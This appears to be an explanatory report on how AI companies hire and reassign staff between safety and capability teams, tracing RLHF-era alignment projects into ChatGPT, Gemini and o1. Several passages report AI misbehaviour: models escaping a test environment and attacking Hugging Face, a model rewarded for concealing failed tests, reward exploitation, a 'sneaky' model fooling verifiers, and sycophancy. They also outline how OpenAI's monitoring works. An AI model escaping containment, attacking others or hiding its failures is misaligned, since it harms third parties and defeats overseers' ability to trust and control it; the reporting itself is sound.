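The next table adds several more jobs. OpenAI's *Researcher, Synthetic RL* is for a team that trains models in artificial environments, and its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)* is for the team that prepares models for ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Post-training Agentic Research Scientist* (2026) are also capability jobs.

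| Company | Safety posts | Capability posts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment Science and Alignment Oversight: $250K–$445K | RL/Reasoning and Synthetic RL: $295K–$445K |
| OpenAI | Alignment: $295K–$500K | Personal AGI: $380K–$500K |
| OpenAI | Agent Safety: $380K–$500K | Context Research: $380K–$500K |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science: $350K–$500K | Reinforcement Learning and Code RL: $500K–$850K |
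| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment: $174K–$253K | Gemini Code and Agentic post-training: $174K–$252K |

Only Anthropic shows a large pay gap. Its range for RL engineers starts at $500K, where its range for alignment researchers ends. The two advertisements date from March and April of the same year, and the Code RL post still had the higher range in August. But the ranges may cover different levels of seniority, and neither includes equity, which can be a large part of a researcher's pay.

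At Google DeepMind the pay ranges are almost identical. The safety post is arguably the better deal, because it requires three years' experience while the Gemini Code post requires five. At OpenAI there is no consistent gap between safety and capability pay. Its Agent Safety team offers as much as its post-training teams, but the two alignment posts from June start lower than any capability post in the table.

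Advertised ranges can also change within months, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Anthropic offered $315K–$340K for an alignment post in January and $350K–$500K for the same post by March. OpenAI's *Researcher, Context* (2026) offered $250K–$380K on the agent post-training team in May, and the company later offered $380K–$500K for a post on that team with a very similar title. OpenAI's lower offers to alignment researchers in June may therefore be partly due to timing.

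### What safety teams say they lack

Managers can also report directly which kinds of researchers they find hard to hire. In 2024 MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, published *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on interviews with people in the field. The report sorted researchers into three types. "Connectors" link theoretical ideas to experiments that could test them, "iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from each result, and "amplifiers" are capable researchers whose main strength is managing people and projects.

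The safety teams at large AI companies mainly wanted iterators, while fast-growing safety organisations put more weight on amplifiers. This fits the advertisements, which emphasise people who can get an experiment working and learn from it. Safety teams might struggle to fill these posts because people who iterate quickly are useful to almost anyone who trains models. OpenAI's RL team, for example, also wants them.

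However, the interviews are more than two years old, and companies' needs may have changed as reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training. The managers also described what they believed they needed, which may differ from what would most have improved their research. A team made up mostly of experimenters may find it easier to recognise a good experimenter than a good theorist.

### Competing for the same applicants

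Consider an engineer with a computer science degree who has spent five years developing machine learning models alongside researchers. For the last two years, the engineer has used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write code and has built the tests that measure its progress. The engineer has never published a paper or worked on safety.

On paper, this engineer meets the minimum requirements for both Google DeepMind posts in the first table. The engineer also fits OpenAI's RL/Reasoning, Alignment Science and Agent Safety posts, and Anthropic's RL post. The only doubtful case is Anthropic's alignment post, which calls for some familiarity with safety research. A few months of reading and a small project might be enough to gain it.

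Safety and capability teams therefore compete for applicants like this one, often inside the same company. When a capability team raises its pay, the safety team has to match it, offer something else, such as work the applicant thinks is more important, or lose some candidates. Anthropic's alignment team is at a disadvantage on advertised pay. OpenAI's Agent Safety team is in a stronger position because it matches the post-training teams' pay and can recruit from them. It is unclear from the advertisements whether OpenAI designed the job with that competition in mind.

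Safety teams face less competition from post-training teams when they hire for other kinds of work. A post-training team would rarely consider a theorist, or a biologist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Safety teams could also reduce the competition by training people who don't yet have the skills both teams want, but they would wait longer for useful work.

The same overlap matters after researchers are hired. Someone hired for safety work on these criteria often meets the entry requirements for capability work from the first day, and capability hires meet the requirements for safety work even more often. Meeting the requirements only gets an applicant considered, and a capability team may have stronger candidates.

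The exceptions are mostly people moving from safety to capability. A researcher who joined OpenAI's Alignment Science team because of their evaluation work might lack the reinforcement learning background that the RL team wants. Someone who joined Google DeepMind's safety team with three years of general software experience would not meet the Gemini Code post's requirements for years of experience, post-training or evaluation.

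These gaps tend to close with time in the job. The evaluation specialist at OpenAI would probably learn reinforcement learning from the team's projects. Google DeepMind's safety engineers apply alignment techniques to frontier models and develop ways to test how well aligned they are. After two years of that work, an engineer hired with three years' experience could meet all the minimum requirements for a job training Gemini to code.

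## How did alignment projects lead their own authors into capability work?

Alignment projects at OpenAI and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) contributed to ChatGPT and, by one account, to Gemini. Some of their authors also helped build o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. But for most of the authors, there is little public evidence of a move from safety to capability work, and a few of the best known kept working on safety.

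Much of the published history of these projects comes from Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and has since left both. In *What just happened?*, a critic's memoir, he argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI that the distinction between alignment and capability research has lost most of its meaning. He relies partly on memory and partly on what colleagues told him, so his account needs checking against the papers and what other participants have said.

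### From human feedback to ChatGPT

In 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, and several colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. OpenAI's researchers later applied the method to language models, starting with tasks such as summarising text. Their long-term interest was scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Geoffrey Irving, for example, proposed debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's statements to help a human judge. Ngo says that Christiano, Irving and Leike all justified their work on RLHF as a first step towards such methods.

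A debate is useless if the model can't follow an argument, and early language models struggled even with simple instructions. In a remark Ngo quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Irving recalled the team's response as "OK, let's just make the language models stronger." Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, pushed to scale up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, arguing in part that stronger models would help alignment research. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported this plan and Christiano opposed it. If Ngo is right, a researcher could want to do RLHF without supporting bigger models, since two people with similar research interests disagreed about scaling.

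By March 2022, OpenAI's Alignment team had used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the imitation step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the much larger GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and still chose them 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples in its prompt.

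The training also lowered the model's scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team greatly reduced this loss, which researchers call an "alignment tax", by mixing some of the original pretraining task into the reinforcement learning. So an alignment team spent part of its time protecting a model's capabilities. It had good reason to, because companies are less likely to adopt a safety method that makes their products worse.

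Ngo cites the contractors' preference for the small model as evidence that RLHF was important to ChatGPT. He describes the losing model as one that OpenAI had already trained to imitate good answers, but in the paper it is GPT-3 without that training. The result therefore shows the combined effect of imitation training and reinforcement learning, and it can't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

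A few months earlier, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had taken GPT-3 in a similar direction, giving it a text-only web browser. The model searched, followed links, scrolled and quoted passages, and then wrote an answer that cited the quotations. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. The citations made supervision easier, because a contractor could check a claim against the quoted passage instead of researching the subject.

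The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one its reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. It was less impressive on questions designed to catch common misconceptions, where 75% of its answers were true but only 54% were both true and informative. Reinforcement learning added little to this selection method, so the team left it out of the final version.

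WebGPT could arguably be called an alignment project. Its acknowledgements credit Christiano and Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, with suggesting the project. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who worked on it, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Ngo says such arguments persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders.

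Ngo calls WebGPT the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. He understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, as well as ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". On this account, OpenAI kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training, which made a good product. It dropped the browser because it was unreliable, although Schulman's argument about honesty depended on it.

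That remark is second-hand, and Ngo does not name the researcher, but WebGPT and InstructGPT were clearly closely connected, because Hilton, Wu, Schulman, Long Ouyang and Xu Jiang worked on both papers. Both papers came out before ChatGPT, so neither could show which of them went on to build it. The InstructGPT paper does show that Amanda Askell had gone to Anthropic and Christiano to the Alignment Research Center. Christiano, who did as much as anyone to develop RLHF, had therefore left OpenAI for a nonprofit devoted to alignment.

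### Gopher and Sparrow

Irving had meanwhile moved to DeepMind, whose leaders doubted that language models were the way to build general AI. Demis Hassabis, who ran the company, thought language was of limited value to a system with no experience of the physical world. Irving replied that language already contained the knowledge of people who had that experience. According to a passage from Mallaby that Ngo quotes, Irving also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this directly, but he urged them to catch up.

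In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested the 280-billion-parameter model on 152 tasks. It beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison. Increasing the model's size helped most in areas such as reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less in logic and mathematics.

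Rae and colleagues call developing safe AI "a central motivation of our work". They argue that people use language to explain subtle wishes, so a machine must be able to discuss those wishes with people in order to do what they want. Proposals such as debate also need models that can follow human reasoning. They conclude that these needs are a reason to work on highly capable models.

The argument gives alignment researchers a reason to do capability research, and it has no obvious stopping point. A model that follows simple arguments will miss difficult ones, so there will always be a case for a stronger model. The argument also doesn't explain why DeepMind needed to build its own when OpenAI already had such a model, although outside researchers could not freely experiment on OpenAI's.

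Irving did much more than advise on Gopher. The credits list him under the design of the model and its training, low-precision arithmetic (which makes training cheaper), the dialogue experiments and the writing. Most of this was capability research if classified by the project's aim, even if Irving did it for safety reasons. He became a capability researcher, at least for a time, because his plan for alignment required a better model.

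His next large project was about alignment. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that could support its answers with evidence from Google Search. The team started with Chinchilla, another DeepMind language model, and wrote 23 rules for it, such as not to make threats, claim to have feelings or give financial advice.

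Human raters chose the best of several replies. They also tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, then recorded whether it did. The team trained separate reward models on these two kinds of judgement and used reinforcement learning to make Sparrow's replies more appealing to raters and less likely to break a rule. After this training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. The training could also make some social biases worse, because raters judged one conversation at a time and could not see patterns across many.

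Irving was one of three people who supervised the Sparrow project. The team chose dialogue partly to gain experience and build software for a later project, in which AI systems would discuss difficult cases with the people supervising them. Both would be just as useful to anyone building a commercial chatbot. Glaese and colleagues acknowledged a different dual use, since their methods could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones.

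Ngo writes that Sparrow was important to the development of Gemini. He quotes Hassabis, who had expected the approach to fail because it seemed too easy, but concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." The quote is good evidence that Sparrow changed the mind of the person in charge. It doesn't show that Gemini's developers used Sparrow's code or data, or that the same people worked on both, and Ngo gives no further evidence for the connection.

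The author lists also show researchers moving from capability work to alignment. Of the 34 authors on Sparrow, an alignment project, 17 had recently helped build Gopher, a large language model. Irving later joined the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government.

### Process supervision and o1

The link between alignment research and o1 begins with work at OpenAI on checking mathematical solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared outcome supervision, in which a reward model learns from whether a solution's final answer is right, with process supervision, in which it learns from feedback on each step. The experiments used models based on GPT-4.

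They paid people to label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, collecting about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and then trained a reward model to predict the labels. To score a whole solution, the reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates together, so a single doubtful step gives the solution a low score. A solution with four steps at 0.95 each scores 0.95⁴ = 0.81, while one with three steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 scores 0.99³ × 0.30 = 0.29.

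Labels are expensive, so the team mostly showed people wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. In a smaller experiment, this selection made the data about 2.6 times as efficient.

For each test problem, a language model wrote many solutions and the reward model picked one. With process supervision, the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a difficult problem set. Process supervision also did better on questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 72.9% correct compared with 63.8% for outcome supervision. The comparison was not entirely fair because the two reward models had learned from different data, so the team repeated it with small models trained on identical solutions, and process supervision again did better.

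Lightman and colleagues thought process supervision had advantages for alignment too. A model rewarded for each step should learn to reason in ways that people approve of and can follow. Outcome supervision can reward a model for reaching the right answer by bad reasoning, and in the worst case might teach it to exploit the reward. Because process supervision also raised scores, they said it had a "negative alignment tax" and hoped this would encourage companies to adopt it.

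However, the experiments measured only how often the chosen solutions reached the right answer. Lightman and colleagues argued for the safety benefits without testing them. Someone interested only in capability could have run the same experiments and been just as pleased with the results. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) surveys ways to improve a model after its main training. It includes process supervision and estimates the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%.

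Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the reward model to train the language model that wrote the solutions, though they called doing so by reinforcement learning "a natural next step." OpenAI later trained o1 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, but it has not explained its method in enough detail to confirm that o1 was that next step.

Hunter Lightman, the paper's first author, discussed o1 in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He said he had spent most of his roughly two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. His team had built several specialised systems for this, but a model trained with the new approach beat them all on mathematics tests. That result helped convince him of the approach, as did seeing the model notice its own mistakes and start again.

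By his own account, Lightman worked on capability for most of his time at the company, including when he wrote the paper, so he does not seem to be an alignment researcher whom a successful project drew into capability work. The paper's discussion of alignment may still have been sincere, since a person can want a model to be both better at mathematics and easier to supervise. He gave this account while discussing a new product on an investment firm's podcast, and might have described his work differently to safety researchers.

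His colleagues came to o1 by other routes. Noam Brown had built poker-playing systems and joined OpenAI interested in making language models think for longer. Ilge Akkaya had joined to work on robotics. Even Ngo does not claim that alignment researchers invented reasoning models, only that it is easy to imagine them doing so if companies had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier.

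### Counting the authors on the o1 list

OpenAI published a list of o1 contributors that separates those who did the reasoning research from those who worked on safety. Comparing it with the author lists of earlier papers is a simple way to see who worked on both o1 and those papers.

Two of these papers came from the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to supervise systems more capable than people until the company disbanded it in 2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models that criticise code. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics sometimes invented bugs, but they also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Critics that find such errors are useful both for supervising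 models and for improving training data.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. They trained a small verifier to judge whether solutions were correct, a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that it would also accept. As training went on, people checking solutions under time limits became more accurate on the helpful model's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky model's.

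In the table, anyone credited with both reasoning research and safety counts under reasoning research.

| Project | Authors | On the o1 list for reasoning research | On the o1 list for safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Sparrow (2022) | 34 | 3 | 1 |
| Process supervision (2023) | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| LLM critics (2024) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Prover-verifier games (2024) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
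| Last three projects, each person counted once | 17 | 8 | 0 |

The five from the process supervision paper are Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe, Ilya Sutskever and Bowen Baker. Nat McAleese worked on both 2024 papers, Maja Trębacz on the one about critics, and Yining Chen on the one about prover-verifier games. The total is not a complete count of the team's authors because it leaves out *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), another Superalignment paper.

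Eight people out of 17 is a large share, and four of them (Lightman, Kosaraju, Cobbe and Sutskever) are among the 21 people whom OpenAI credits as o1's "foundational contributors". But this overlap shows only that the projects shared personnel, not that anyone's motives changed or that OpenAI formally transferred anyone. The list doesn't include dates or hours, and the two 2024 papers appeared only a couple of months before o1's first release, so their authors may have worked on the papers and o1 at the same time.

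The total also depends heavily on the process supervision paper, which is the hardest of the three to classify as alignment research. Without it, the count is three out of ten. The process supervision team already had close ties to the people who would build o1. The paper's acknowledgments name 15 people, and 11 of them are also on the o1 list, including several o1 leaders. Both projects needed people who could train models to do mathematics, which would explain much of the overlap whatever the authors thought about safety.

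The older projects fit Ngo's account less well than one might expect. He names three researchers as having joined WebGPT for alignment reasons, but none of them is on the o1 list. The four WebGPT authors on it are Cobbe, Kosaraju, Suchir Balaji and Christopher Hesse. Both InstructGPT authors on the list, Sandhini Agarwal and Chong Zhang, worked on o1's safety. Leike helped to lead InstructGPT and was an author of all three later papers, but he is not on the list. Some of the missing authors had left OpenAI before o1, so their absence is weak evidence about what they would have done if they had stayed.

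McAleese and Trębacz come closest to having moved from alignment to capability work. Both were lead authors on Sparrow at DeepMind, then moved to OpenAI, where they trained the critics and contributed to o1's reasoning research. Amelia Glaese, another lead author on Sparrow, is credited on o1, as Mia Glaese, for both reasoning research and safety leadership. Jonathan Uesato, also a Sparrow author, moved in the opposite direction. He had led an earlier DeepMind study of process supervision, a method with an obvious use in reasoning models, but his o1 credit is for testing the model's dangerous abilities.

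### SWE-bench Verified

Like training methods, evaluations built for safety can have a second use. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in public software projects. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which checks models for dangerous abilities, wanted to use it to track how much software work a model could do without human help. But some of the tasks had vague instructions, and others had tests that rejected correct solutions. In August 2024, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to publish SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional software developers had checked for these faults.

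The repair helped capability teams as well as risk evaluators. Companies began quoting their SWE-bench Verified scores when they launched new models, and for a time the benchmark was a standard measure of coding ability. This gave capability teams a commercial reason to raise scores that the Preparedness team had meant to use as a warning.

It is harder to tell whether SWE-bench Verified changed its makers' careers. OpenAI credits 17 people with Preparedness evaluations of o1. Three of them, Kevin Liu, Katy Shi and Michele Wang, are also credited with reasoning research on the same model, but nothing in the credits connects that research to the benchmark. A capability team could use the benchmark without hiring its makers, whereas a complicated training method is much easier to adopt with help from the people who developed it.

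## Whom have companies moved between safety and capability teams?

Only a few people are publicly known to have moved from safety to capability work within the same company. More often, a company closed or merged a safety team, and at least some of the team's members continued similar work under a new manager. Nearly all the known cases come from OpenAI, so they may not be typical of Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

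The table compares the moves that have the most public detail. It lists who decided on each move, what the new job was, and whether that job used the person's old skills. The skill entries are inferences from what the jobs involve, because companies rarely explain why they chose someone.

| Move | Who decided | New job | Were the old skills useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry, July 2024 | OpenAI | AI reasoning | Probably, for experiments and evaluation |
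| Pavel Izmailov, by April 2024 | Unclear | Reasoning | Probably, for training models |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, 2025 | Candela, by his own account | Healthcare uses of AI | His coding skills were, but not his experience of managing risk |
| John Schulman, May 2024 | OpenAI | Leading alignment research as well as post-training | Yes |
| Model behaviour team, 2025 | OpenAI | Similar work within post-training | Yes |
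| Mission Alignment team, early 2026 | OpenAI | Various other teams | Unclear |
| OpenAI's safety teams, July 2026 | OpenAI | Similar work under a research vice-president | Yes |
| Anthropic's product engineers, 2026 | Anthropic | Security, reliability and privacy | Yes, for software engineering |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Leike | Alignment research at Anthropic | Yes |

### Three people who left safety teams

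Mądry, a professor at MIT, was the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team. The newsletter Obsolete, citing The Information, says the company removed him from that post in July 2024 without a public announcement and assigned him to work on AI reasoning. OpenAI told CNBC at the time that he would still work on AI safety, so even this move, the best known of its kind, may have been only a partial change.

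Mądry probably used his experience designing experiments and evaluations in the new job, but had less need for his knowledge of how someone might use a model to make a weapon.

It is harder to say whether his skills caused the move. OpenAI released o1 about two months later, so it had an obvious use for another experienced researcher. But its managers may have wanted someone else to run Preparedness and then looked for a suitable job for Mądry. The move came days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about safety at the company, so the letter itself cannot have prompted it.

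A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role there with any real power. If so, the safety staff lost an advocate as well as a researcher, and hiring someone with the same technical skills would not have fully replaced him.

Izmailov co-wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the Superalignment team's paper on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. He reportedly moved from that team to work on reasoning before he left OpenAI in April 2024. His experience training language models would have helped in either job. It is unclear whether he asked to move or a manager asked him to.

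Candela, who replaced Mądry, also left the Preparedness job within a year. In April 2025 he announced that he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare applications of AI. He had first become a manager in 2009, had not contributed code for 11 years, and wanted to build things again. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that he would probably stay involved in preparedness in some way.

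Candela's account suggests that he moved out of personal preference, because he wanted to recover skills his safety job had not required. If his account is complete, the overlap between alignment and capability research had little to do with his decision.

### What happened to the Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team the same month. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power.

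Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who ran post-training, took over the team's work. His own job changed because he became responsible for alignment research, though on an organisation chart the move would look like a capability team absorbing an alignment team. He had helped develop both WebGPT and InstructGPT, and few people were as well qualified to lead either kind of work. After two abrupt resignations, OpenAI may have valued his seniority and his colleagues' trust in him just as much.

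Goldman (2024) interviewed the former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo for *Exodus at OpenAI* and reported that some of the remaining members joined other teams where they could pursue similar projects. Those researchers changed managers but were not assigned different work, at least at first.

TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that OpenAI was making a similar change, moving its model behaviour team into post-training. The team's roughly 14 researchers shaped how the company's models talk to people and tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that this work belonged closer to the development of the main models.

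The researchers' skills fitted the new department well, since post-training is where a company would normally correct sycophancy. But their priorities may conflict with those of their new colleagues, which matters more than the fit in skills. For example, users may prefer a flattering model, so a post-training team that relies on their ratings could end up rewarding the flattery that the behaviour researchers are trying to remove.

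### Two teams that did other kinds of safety work

In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned after more than six years there. OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team and moved its work to other departments. Brundage had argued that no leading company was ready for AGI, and he said limits on what he could publish were one reason he left.

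OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team since its creation in September 2024, became the company's "chief futurist". He announced in July that he was leaving.

OpenAI created the team to promote the company's mission and described its work as communication. Explaining a mission to employees and the public takes very different skills from training a model to be honest. But the team's name makes its closure sound like a loss of alignment researchers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team the successor to Superalignment. Without knowing which teams the seven people joined, we shouldn't count them as alignment researchers who moved to capability work.

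These closures are poor evidence about shared technical skills, but they are still relevant to safety because a company may need people who ask whether it is ready for what it is building.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. This was a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

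Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. The two accounts differ on whether those staff still form a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

The arrangement may also be older than the dispute, since an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams already shared the preparedness work, including teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The company had put decisions about that work, such as which safeguards a model needs, under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the committee at the time, left OpenAI in July 2026.

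Constantin's main concern is that no single team can now assess a model's risks as a whole. One group might find that a model is moderately good at hacking, and another that it can work for days without help. Neither result might be alarming by itself, but a model with both abilities could attack many targets before anyone noticed. Someone has to consider the results together. By OpenAI's account, Jain could do this, although an executive with many other duties may do it less thoroughly than a dedicated team.

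Neither account shows risk evaluators becoming capability researchers. The aim of a biology specialist's work might have changed if the specialist joined a group that trains models to do biology, but not if the group builds safeguards. OpenAI says the leaders report to the head of safety, which makes a move to safeguards work more likely, at least for the leaders.

### Should safety teams report to a head of research?

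The July 2026 merger was much broader. OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Jain replaced him on an interim basis.

Chen explained the decision in a memo that Maxwell Zeff of Wired saw. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen wanted safety staff to influence models, products and launches earlier and more directly.

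There is a good technical argument for having alignment researchers work alongside the training team. Suppose a grader has been rewarding a model for concealing failed tests. An alignment researcher working with that team might notice after a day and have the grader changed. A separate safety team that first sees the finished model would have fewer options. It could ask for more training, which costs money and delays the launch, or recommend releasing the model with a known fault.

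The Next Web reports that critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. For example, a head of research who has promised a new model by the end of the month would have to weigh a safety researcher's worrying but ambiguous result against that deadline. If safety had its own executive, the disagreement would be more likely to reach someone above both executives.

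Both arguments can be right, because they concern different jobs. Improving a model during training requires constant contact with the people who train it, while deciding whether to release it requires someone who is free to say no. A company could put its alignment researchers in the research team and leave the release decision to a separate group. Some people would object to being in either group, since the researchers who know a model best are often the ones who trained it.

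The choice of Glaese weakens the critics' case somewhat. She was already OpenAI's head of alignment and had been a lead author of the Sparrow paper at DeepMind, so the safety teams were placed under someone with a background in their work. But the reporting line could remain after she leaves, and her successor might come from pretraining and have much less interest in alignment.

Researchers may also have somewhere else to take a concern. In 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, and later chose Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to chair it. Such a committee can act only on problems it hears about. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety information was so scattered inside OpenAI that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. That complaint supports Chen's case for better coordination as much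 as the critics' case for independent oversight.

In August, in response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. When its monitoring system raises one of its most serious alerts, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

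So a company can delay its own research after placing safety under a research executive. In this case, though, the company's models had just attacked another company, and almost any manager would have seen a reason to stop. The critics worry more about less obvious cases, such as a doubtful test result in the week before a launch. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how often objections from safety staff changed or delayed a release before and after the merger.

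The merger could also make reassignments easier, because one executive now oversees safety and research teams whose members have many of the same skills. She can lend alignment researchers to an important training run that has fallen behind, or capability engineers to a safety project, without negotiating with another department. There is no public evidence yet of which happens more often.

OpenAI has since split up its robotics group in much the same way, according to Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*, a Russian news item based on a report in Fortune. The robotics researchers joined the core research group under Chen, while specialists in hardware and applied robotics went to a division under Greg Brockman, the company's president. General-purpose models had proved able to control robots directly, which made a separate research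 group less necessary.

Some of the safety mergers may have a similar explanation. As alignment and capability researchers come to use the same training methods, a manager may see less reason to keep them apart. But a safety team loses more by merging than a robotics team does, because it has to judge whether its colleagues' work is safe to release.

### Engineers who moved to security

The largest recent moves towards safety involved engineers who build and run products. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI has reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security, though that figure is less certain than Anthropic's, which the company announced itself.

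OpenAI separates its safeguards into security, which limits what a model can reach, alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely, and monitoring, which detects them. These involve quite different work, so it would be wrong to describe these engineers as 150 new alignment researchers.

- **Security** engineers confine the code that a model writes, cut risky workloads off from the internet and test the barriers with simulated attacks. A product engineer who has run a large online service may already know a good deal about networks and permissions.
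- **Alignment** researchers improve reward models and train models to be honest about what they have done. A product engineer might need months of study to do this well.
- **Monitoring** needs both kinds of knowledge. OpenAI's system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and then passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Building the detectors takes skill in machine learning, while sending alerts to the right people is closer to ordinary software engineering.

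Knowing how to run models efficiently, a skill from capability research, is also useful for monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. An engineer with this skill could make it affordable to monitor more models.

Security work reduces risks from AI, so the engineers who moved to it joined the safety staff, broadly defined. Those who moved to reliability may spend most of their time keeping a service online, which has a much weaker connection to safety. Many of the engineers were probably not capability researchers before the move, because building a billing page or a mobile app doesn't make a model more capable. Anthropic could move so many people at once because the new work relied on software engineering, a far more common skill than experience with reinforcement learning.

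Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people to global affairs, the part of the company that handles law and public policy. This took the team further from the people who train models, whereas OpenAI's merger brought safety staff closer to them. The move might have made Google's team more independent of product deadlines, but also less able to change a model during training. It is also weak evidence about alignment researchers' careers, because a policy specialist and a reinforcement learning engineer would have very different prospects in a global affairs department.

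### Moves to rival companies

Researchers who change employers often keep doing the same kind of work. In the month Leike left OpenAI, Anthropic hired him to lead a new safety team, according to Improve the News' *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team* (2024). OpenAI lost an alignment researcher, but the field did not, because he went from one alignment team to another.

Andrea Vallone made a similar move. She had led OpenAI's research on how its models should respond to users in distress, and by early 2026 she had joined Anthropic's alignment team. TechBriefly's *openai loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid chatgpt pivot* (2026) links departures from OpenAI in that period to its change from a research laboratory into a product-led company. In December 2025, Altman told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. The change may have influenced Vallone, but a company-wide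 trend is weak evidence of one person's motives.

Schulman is harder to classify. He was running post-training at OpenAI when he took over its alignment research in May 2024. That August he joined Anthropic's alignment team, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. In February 2025 he moved to Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

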